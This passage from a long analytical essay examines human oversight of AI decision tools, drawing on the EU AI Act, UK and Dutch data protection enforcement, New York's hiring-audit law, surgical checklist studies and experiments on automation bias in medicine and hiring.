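Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts these results but notes that when participants chose again later, they kept picking the face they had defended. In a similar study, people who unknowingly defended the opposite of their own view on a policy often still held the new view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it. Peters argues that giving a reason commits people to act on it. A recruiter who rejects one applicant for lack of experience will face criticism for overlooking the same lack in the next. A program that explains a separate AI system's decisions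 has no such effect on how that system decides.

The same experiments show that people can commit themselves to a reason that was false to begin with, so consistency doesn't prove honesty or insight. Peters knew of no study that compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. The contrast is also less clear for newer AI agents that write out their reasoning before they act, because what they write can affect what they do. In either case, an employer can check whether the stated reasons match later decisions.

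### Equal standards without identical methods

Hardoon proposes that people and AI should meet equal standards for outcomes, such as the same maximum rate of wrong answers in comparable cases, and that organisations should measure both by the same methods, including continuous data collection. But equal standards don't require the same methods of measurement. Engineers test a thermostat and a boiler differently, even though both are parts of one heating system.

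A call centre might decide that no more than 2% of answers to billing questions may be wrong, that callers with a regional accent must be served as well as everyone else, and that staff must correct any dangerous advice within an hour. It could check the AI by running thousands of old questions through it before every update, and check operators using test calls and a sample of recordings.

Holding people and AI to the same standard requires a fair comparison. If the AI and the operators each make 200 errors, and a manager checks all of the AI's calls but only 2% of the operators', the manager will find 200 AI errors and about four human ones. The cases must also be similarly difficult. Suppose the AI handles the easy calls and gets 2% wrong, while operators handle the hard ones and get 6% wrong. The operators will look worse even if the AI would have got 20% of the hard calls wrong.

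Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, offer a way to make such comparisons for discrimination. An analyst first uses all the available information to estimate what is at stake in each case, such as the chance that a pedestrian is carrying a weapon. The analyst then compares how often members of different groups receive the same decision at the same estimated risk. For police searches, the measure is the average, across levels of risk, of

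Pr(search | group, risk) − Pr(search | reference group, risk).

A positive result means that officers search the group more often than its risk justifies, whatever their intentions. Analysts can apply the same calculation to software.

Jung and colleagues tested it on 2.2 million stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. A conventional analysis that adjusted for everything on the officers' forms reduced the gap to 3 or 4 percentage points. Adjusting only for the risk of carrying a weapon left a gap of about 15 points. The conventional analysis treated reasons such as "furtive movements" as legitimate, although they correlated with race and predicted weapons poorly.

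The police knew for certain whether someone had a weapon only if they frisked that person, so the risk estimates could be wrong. Large gaps remained even when Jung and colleagues allowed for an average error of half the overall rate at which frisks found weapons. Employers comparing recruiters with hiring software would face the same problem with rejected applicants.

Auditors can test AI systems in some ways that they can't test people. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, point out that algorithms require much more specific instructions than human decisions usually do, which makes discrimination easier to investigate. An auditor with access to hiring software can submit the same CV under two names and compare the scores, whereas a recruiter might remember the first CV. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn that algorithms, as organisations currently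 use them, can increase the risk of discrimination. If an auditor can run 10,000 such tests overnight without inconveniencing anyone, the fact that nobody can test a recruiter this way would be a poor reason not to run them.

### Differences between people and machines

One AI model can answer every call, so one mistake can reach many people. Suppose a team of 100 operators gets 2% of 10,000 calls wrong, and an AI does too. If all 200 people with a wrong answer ring back and reach a different operator, about four will get a second wrong answer, assuming the operators' mistakes are unrelated. With the AI, all 200 will get a second wrong answer if it repeats its answers.

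Zerilli and colleagues respond that some people's decisions also affect millions, as a supreme court's do. They argue that wider reach raises the stakes, so anyone who has it should face more scrutiny. This argument supports equal standards if the standard covers more than the average error rate. For example, a call centre could limit how many callers any single fault can affect, whether the fault is in a model or in a misleading script that every operator reads. The methods should still differ for people and models. A model needs extensive testing before each release and a quick way to stop it, but one correction can fix every copy, while 100 operators may need retraining.

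A blog post, *The red flag for AI?*, argues for lighter controls on AI by comparing it with people. It proposes managing AI much as companies already manage staff, with selective checks that reflect earned trust. For a small class of decisions that seriously affect someone, it would keep a human who can hear that person and change the outcome. This approach would save reviewers a lot of time. However, updating a model can be like replacing the whole staff at once, so a good record for one version may not carry over to the next.

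People have their own rights and interests. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention but do not develop the idea that people's right to privacy might justify scrutinizing them less intrusively than machines. Watching an operator's face for signs of fatigue, even where the law allows it, is quite different from storing an AI agent's every action.

This objection applies more to Hardoon's methods than to his standard, because dangerous advice harms a caller equally whether a person or an AI gives it. A call centre can protect callers by less intrusive means, such as shorter shifts, a cap on transferred calls and occasional test calls. If it is less certain about its operators' error rates than about the AI's, it can add a second check for the most dangerous calls. Its response to failure will also differ, because it can withdraw a model immediately but owes a struggling operator rest, training and a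 fair hearing.

Unlike an AI system, a human operator can lose a job or face a lawsuit over a serious mistake. Zerilli and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't justify stricter standards for AI, because penalties exist to counter bad motives that machines lack. That argument is too quick because, if Hill is right, an AI system can do harm without any human-like motive by fulfilling its instructions in an unexpected way. Responsibility also has purposes besides deterrence, since someone has to answer to the injured person and put things right.

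The organisation can do that whether a person or a machine made the mistake. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, recommends that public agencies keep the existing human standard of explanation when they use AI. The agency then remains fully responsible for its decisions, however it makes them. The threat of punishment may well make individual operators more careful, but if so, their error rate should be lower.

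A stronger objection to equal standards is that AI may become much better than people. Zerilli and colleagues accept that a stricter standard would probably be justified for AI that was far more accurate and less discriminatory. If a model could answer billing questions with an error rate of 0.5%, a 2% limit would let its supplier leave many avoidable errors in place. The company would also need a reason to keep sending those questions to people who made four times as many mistakes, such as callers wanting to speak to a person or operators handling unusual problems better. A sensible rule would set a maximum of 2% for both and require either to do better where it can at a reasonable cost.

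Even so, both could meet the limit while the call centre as a whole failed. The AI might keep its error rate down by transferring every difficult call, and the operators might do so by spending twice as long on each one. Many callers would then give up in the queue, and neither error rate would include them. Hardoon insists on measuring the whole loop, which is most useful in cases like this.

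## What the law requires and what inspections find

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between an AI system's provider and its deployer. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must make oversight possible. The deployer, such as a hospital, bank or employer that uses the system, must provide the people who carry it out. These duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public administration.

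### What providers build and deployers staff

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and bring the system to a safe stop. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

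The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it and alert the authorities if it appears to present a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and deployers must tell people when one helps to decide something about them.

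These duties overlap a good deal with Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. A working override function and the authority to use it give a reviewer causal power, and the provider's instructions help with epistemic access. But neither article sets a minimum time per case. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a deployer could give the same trained reviewer ten minutes per case or one minute.

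An inspector who only reads documents can verify some of these duties much better than others.

| Duty | Who has it | What documents can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enable people to understand the system's limits | Provider | The manual describes known weaknesses | Whether reviewers recognise a failure when they see one |
| Enable awareness of automation bias | Provider | The screen or manual carries a warning | Whether reviewers still follow wrong outputs |
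| Enable overrides and a safe stop | Provider | Both functions worked in a test | Whether anyone uses them in the right cases, and in time |
| Assign competent people with authority and support | Deployer | Names, training records, job descriptions | Whether they have enough time, and whether managers tolerate overrides |
| Keep logs for six months | Deployer | The logs themselves | Little |
| Inform workers and affected people | Deployer | Copies of the notices | Whether people understood them |

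*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test compliance. An auditor can tick items on a checklist, such as "there is a stop button", or can record whether the overseers, while monitoring the system for a set period, detect its bad outputs and override them correctly.

The second method measures what Article 14 is meant to achieve, but it costs far more and needs people who know how to run such studies. A result from one workplace may not hold in another, and nobody has settled whether to repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two methods, for example by testing people when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. The Polish employment service could have ticked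 the box for an override function, even though some managers forbade advisors to use it.

### The clause on automation bias

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier examine the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. As far as they know, no earlier EU law names a cognitive bias. The drafting history doesn't explain why legislators named automation bias but not others, such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person.

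Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider, who controls only some of its causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but workload, tiredness, training and accountability also affect automation bias, and those are largely up to the deployer. The article on deployers' duties doesn't mention automation bias. They think courts could read a similar duty into its requirement for competence, training and support. That seems reasonable, though a deployer could dispute it.

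Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't satisfy the clause just by printing a warning, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so someone has to check that the warning works.

Proving a breach would be hard. A hiring manager who accepts a wrongly low score may have deferred to the software, or may have read the answers and made the same mistake independently. A single decision doesn't show which happened, and re-running the process as an experiment would probably cost too much for a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewers were told and the time stamps on their decisions. A rejection two seconds after the file opened would be fairly strong evidence that nobody read it. A rejection after five minutes would prove much less, since the manager might have spent that time on something else.

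Courts may also lack a ground truth. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow, a provider treats hiring as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. An employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. That fails the provider's test, but one more invitation to a woman would have raised the ratio to 100%. The employer may still decide the process was fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind it to the provider's threshold.

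The clause requires providers to guard against too much reliance on the AI, but not too little. A provider could therefore try to comply by encouraging reviewers to doubt everything. If the AI's outputs are rarely wrong, this could easily increase total errors. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have preferred some extra human error to a shift of power to machines. If so, the legislators' goal differed from the one stated in Article 14, which is to reduce harm.

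The clause may not apply to some systems. A provider can conclude from its own assessment that a system in a listed field such as hiring isn't high-risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence, without proper human review, an assessment that a person has already completed. But because of automation bias, a system meant only to support a decision can end up effectively making it.

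### Later deadlines and a draft standard

The EU has postponed these duties through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields, including hiring, credit and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by existing product laws, such as those on medical devices.

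Providers will probably look to technical standards for the details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards turn the Act's requirements into specifications that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. The standard on oversight was still a draft in autumn 2026. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October as the end of the public enquiry.

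Judging by the contents list that DIN published, the draft is more ambitious than a simple checklist. It has separate clauses on reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously, as well as clauses on reaction time, overload and what to do when real-time intervention isn't technically possible. One clause is headed "Testing for automation bias", which is encouraging because Laux and Ruschemeier doubted that standards bodies would require such tests. However, the clauses on awareness and testing together take up less than a page, and the test's value depends heavily on whether it involves real reviewers and wrong outputs.

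Critics of the draft may not get their changes into the first edition. In October 2025 the European standards bodies adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up work on AI. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and defer comments to the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, companies could spend some years following a test that reviewers had already criticised.

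National authorities are offering their own advice until the standards are ready. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, is explicitly interim. Inspectors can't yet enforce Articles 14 and 26, so the findings available so far were made under data protection law.

### Real influence as a legal test

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is "solely" automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The ICO explains that involvement is meaningful if a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate doesn't meet this test. A psychologist who helped design how a system scores candidates doesn't meet it either, because that work ended long before any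 particular candidate applied.

If a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must give them information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). These particular rules don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

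Rubber-stamping is therefore not always unlawful in itself. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox explains that the new law replaced a general ban on automated decisions, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive system based on safeguards. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive information such as health data. An employer may let software reject applicants, but it has to recognise that the software is making the decision.

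Passing the test also doesn't depend on whether the person improves the result. A reviewer who studies every file and overrides the AI freely is meaningfully involved even if they introduce more errors than they fix. Leaving every output alone without thinking about it doesn't count as meaningful involvement, even if every output is correct. This makes sense if the law is meant to keep people from being subject to a machine without knowing it, but an employer can't cite a favourable legal assessment as evidence of accuracy.

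The guidance on how to apply the test took longer than the law. The ICO (2026) consulted on a draft from 31 March to 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, a law firm's article from August, forecast that the final guidance would appear that summer. It also forecast a separate statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, no earlier than 2027. The code was still pending when Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) appeared on 9 November.

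The EU's GDPR, which applies in the Netherlands, still generally prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects. The Dutch data protection authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025, after a public consultation. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the guidance as a set of examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance, meant to ensure that intervention has a practical purpose and isn't just symbolic. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the regulator argued in its consultation draft that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted. An organisation can point to a policy to show that reviewers have this authority, but it needs to know which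 outputs were wrong to show that they use it when they should.

The EU's top court also looks beyond formal powers. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, it held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's final choice depends decisively on it, even if a bank employee has the power to choose differently. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

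Companies tend to describe their human oversight more favourably than regulators do. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automated decisions about its drivers, in a case that began with a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 of them. Uber said that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* reports that a company in Spain told the data protection authority that its planned CV-ranking tool was only for support and that a human would always make the final decision. The authority issued a preventive warning, which is not a penalty, and said that the human must be able to assess the score critically and reach a conclusion that the tool hasn't predetermined.

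### What the ICO found among employers

The ICO's recruitment study of March 2026 examined this kind of claim at more organisations. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) reports that over 30 employers talked to the regulator, all voluntarily. Most told the ICO that they used their tools for "decision support". They generally required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. They argued that a person was therefore meaningfully involved.

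The evidence the ICO saw indicated that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The employers couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

In the ICO's example, the manager only glanced at the red candidates, so the ICO classifies those rejections as solely automated. The same manager may have been meaningfully involved in choosing among the green candidates. One hiring process can contain both kinds of decision, so an employer has to assess each stage and each group of candidates separately.

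Rejected candidates got the least review partly because employers buy these tools to save time. The ICO found that the tension between efficiency and human involvement was greatest when employers turned people down. In its example of 10,000 applications for 100 roles, spending five minutes on each would take 833 hours, or about 104 working days. A manager who needs 100 good recruits can find them among the high scorers without reading the rest, so a wrongly low score hurts the applicant far more than the employer.

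Because employers didn't realise they were making automated decisions, they hadn't put the required safeguards in place, and their privacy notices didn't properly tell candidates how the decisions worked. The ICO found that many did have ordinary procedures for challenging a rejection, which they could build on. A few regularly reviewed their outcomes for bias, but many hadn't fully assessed whether their process was fair.

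Employers can now either arrange a proper human review of every candidate, including the low scorers, or accept that the software decides and apply the safeguards. The second option may be more realistic for a company with 10,000 applicants, and candidates might be better off with a working appeal than with a manager's quick look at their application. But candidates have to suspect a mistake before they appeal, which is hard when they have received only a rejection.

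The ICO calls its findings a snapshot. It looked at the employers' processes but didn't examine outcomes or actual cases of harm, so the study can't show how many suitable people the employers rejected, or whether careful review would have led them to accept those people without accepting as many unsuitable ones. The employers were also not a random sample. Those willing to talk to a regulator may well be more confident in their practices than most, in which case practices elsewhere would be worse, but this is a guess. The ICO doesn't say how many employers fell short.

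Survey results are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they check its outputs. 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. These answers concern AI in general, including uses that don't affect anyone's job or benefits. More importantly, the employers in the recruitment study would probably have said the same, because they did have people checking outputs, but those people spent their time on the candidates likely to be hired.

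The same problem affects estimates of how common automated decisions are. The ICO cites a 2024 survey in which 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported making them, rising to 10% of large firms. It reasons that the figure is low because organisations classify many systems with some human involvement as "decision support". Its own recruitment study gives good reason to doubt that classification. The true share could be much higher, but a survey that relies on organisations to classify their own systems can't show by how much.

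### New York's posted audits

New York City tried a narrower approach, with a short list of duties that anyone could check from outside. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to have had it audited for bias by an independent auditor within the past year, post a summary of the audit online and notify candidates in advance. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups, using the same kind of ratio as in Laux and Ruschemeier's example. The law sets no passing mark, so an employer can post a poor result and keep using the tool.

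In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool. Others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered, because the city's rules apply only if the tool's output outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. An employer that regards its software as decision support can therefore conclude that it has nothing to publish. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

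The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because applicants seldom know that software scored them, and most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline failed to reach the right department. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same public material for those companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The number of violations on record therefore depends heavily on who inspects and is a poor measure of employers' compliance.

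A review in Australia had a similar problem. The information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that all 23 published the general information that freedom of information law requires, but only four disclosed that they automated decisions. One regulator stated that it used no AI without human oversight, while other documents showed that it calculated fees automatically. Both may be true, since a fee calculator needn't involve AI, but the regulator's statement would probably mislead readers.

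Even perfect compliance in New York would reveal little about joint decisions, because the audit measures only the tool, not how managers use its scores. A manager could correct a biased ranking or make a fair one worse without changing the posted ratio.

### The surgical checklist

Medicine has better evidence on checklists because hospitals record deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the procedure, and counts the sponges and instruments at the end.

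Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. Many health systems soon adopted the checklist, and some made it compulsory.

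Ontario was one of them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared over 100,000 operations in the three months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with a similar number in the three months after. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. These results are consistent with a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with anything close to the halving in the first study.

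| Study | Hospitals | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues (2009) | 8 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues (2014) | 101 | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams may have ticked off items on the checklist without doing what they called for. The figure for checklist use, more than 90% of operations, came from the hospitals themselves. In an editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum*, Leape (2014) argued that a checklist prevents complications only when teams carry out the actions it lists, and he thought it likely that many teams weren't doing so.

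Records can show full compliance even when practice falls far short. Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, observed 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the pre-incision part of the checklist. No team completed every item, and on average teams completed four of the 13.

The first study's estimate of the benefit may also have been too high. It had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements during the same period could have saved some of the patients. The teams had training and local leaders, and they knew researchers were collecting data. Ontario's hospitals started with less than half the death rate of those in the first study, so they had less room to improve, and three months may be too short for surgical teams to change how they work. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the two studies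 alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

Later evidence favours the checklist when hospitals put effort into introducing it. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced it in random order across surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this could have been chance. Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative*, studied 14 South Carolina hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme with training and support. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at these hospitals, while they rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the others in the state. Hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and finish it may be improving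 in other ways too, so the Norwegian trial is the stronger evidence.

Completion records can mislead even when they are accurate. Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality*, studied more than 25,000 patients at a Dutch hospital. After adjustment, patients whose team completed the whole checklist had less than half the odds of death of patients treated before it was introduced. Patients whose team completed only part of it had odds no lower than before. Some of that difference may reflect emergencies, in which patients are more likely to die and staff have less time for paperwork. An employer that compared fully documented AI reviews with incomplete ones could likewise give documentation too much credit for better outcomes, since reviewers may fill in every field for easy cases and skip some for hard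 ones.

A checklist can remind a competent team of a step they would otherwise forget, ensure that an override function and a trained reviewer exist, and give an inspector a clear violation to act on if either is missing. It is most reliable for duties that can be met with a document or a piece of equipment, such as keeping logs. When the duty is to exercise judgement, a ticked box does not show that anyone exercised it. To find out whether the hiring manager's review helps the red candidates, the employer would have to watch the manager at work or have someone independently reassess a sample of the people the manager rejected.

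## What controlled experiments show

In an experiment, researchers can use cases with known answers and decide in advance which ones the AI will get wrong. They can then count how many of the AI's mistakes people correct and how many of its correct answers people change to wrong ones. Researchers can also randomly assign people to different designs. For example, half might see the AI's answer before forming their own, and the other half after. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in skill and experience, so a clear difference in results probably comes from the design.

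Several experiments report only overall accuracy, which combines the catch rate with the false override rate. Some have no group working without AI, so they can't show whether the AI helped.

### An AI that gradually failed

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when a reliable AI stops working. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that the researchers described as 96% accurate. The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations so that they were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound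 on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. At the start, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. Once the AI began to fail, they did better than it did, but worse than people judging the same recordings unaided. In every block, participants working with the AI therefore did worse than the AI alone, unaided people, or both.

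Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the 58% accuracy means participants caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% they would have caught by tossing a coin. In the first block, the AI made only one mistake, so for accuracy to be 81%, participants must have wrongly changed between about 10% and 21% of its correct outputs, depending on how often they caught that mistake.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. Even when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, only 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

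Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to protect independent judgement. It made no difference overall. In the last block, the people who answered first did worse, getting 52% right against 65% for the others, but with 24 people in each group that difference may not replicate.

The people who judged first often gave up a correct answer. Their unaided accuracy held steady as the AI failed, but their confidence in their own answers had dropped by the third block. Their trust in the AI didn't clearly drop until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent AI doubted themselves instead of the AI.

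That reaction was sensible given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right about six times in seven, whether or not the doctor answered first. The frequency of disagreement was a better clue that the AI was wrong. With such an AI, the doctor should expect to disagree on about 22% of recordings, but in the last block the AI contradicted every correct answer. Participants didn't learn the right answers as they went along, so they had to notice the frequent disagreement themselves.

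The last block is harder to interpret than the others because the AI became wrong every time at the same point that the pictures stopped matching the sounds. The blocks also came in the same order for everyone, so tiredness could have contributed. However, the people who judged first saw the same mismatched pictures before the AI's answer appeared, and their first answers were not clearly less accurate than in earlier blocks. The wrong recommendations therefore seem the likelier cause of the decline, at least in that group.

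### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Catch rates can be much lower than this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was right, radiologists of every experience level gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

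Chatbots can mislead doctors too, including those trained to check them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team in Lahore ran in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

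Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Their preferred diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 91% for the others. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

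Automation bias is only part of that loss. The comparison group had correct advice on the same three cases, so the gap between the groups combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help. A third group without a chatbot would have separated the two effects. The mammography figures can't separate them either, because they compare correct suggestions with wrong ones.

People also reject correct advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds with and without an AI that the researchers had developed. Half of the patients had severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve, and the AI flagged all of them. The cardiologists missed 21% of these cases unaided and 16% with the AI's help, an improvement that could be due to chance. They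 had some reason for caution, since the AI also flagged 18 of the 50 patients with moderate narrowing. But teaching these cardiologists only to be more sceptical of AI would probably have made them miss more severe cases.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals protect applicants from a biased AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It first collected data on 528 people in Italy and Germany, who served as the "applicants". They did as many sums as they could in five minutes as a proxy for job performance, then received money and chose how much to send back as a proxy for repaying a loan.

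The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models used neither attribute.

Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. About a third worked alone, a third with a generic AI and a third with a fair one. Participants earned more if an applicant they picked did well. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and assured users of the fair AI that relying on it would not.

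The professionals did not follow either kind of AI very often, and they followed both at the same rate. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

The AI still changed who got picked. Professionals working alone favoured women over otherwise similar men. This gap disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also disadvantaged Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. The AI's bias affected people's choices even though they departed from its clear preference 45% of the time. An auditor who saw that rate might reasonably conclude that people were thinking for themselves, and many probably were.

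The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, about as much with an AI as without one. Some professionals overrode the fair AI to pick the kind of applicant they had said they preferred. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

The Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports this, since removing gender from the model helped women more than warning a professional about a model that used it. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring both outcomes and overrides for bias, and setting clearer rules on when to override, which participants asked for in follow-up interviews. Participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so an employer that expects reviewers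 to correct bias needs to tell them this is part of the job.

The stakes in the European experiment were only a few euros, and the professionals knew just six facts about each applicant. The generic models were also more accurate than the fair ones, at about 91% against 85%, so people paid for results had a reason to follow them. People can defer to AI much more in other settings. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people largely copied a racially biased AI. The qualified candidates there had equal credentials, so participants had little other information to help them choose. In the European experiment, applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had strong views about all three.

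### When the combination beats both

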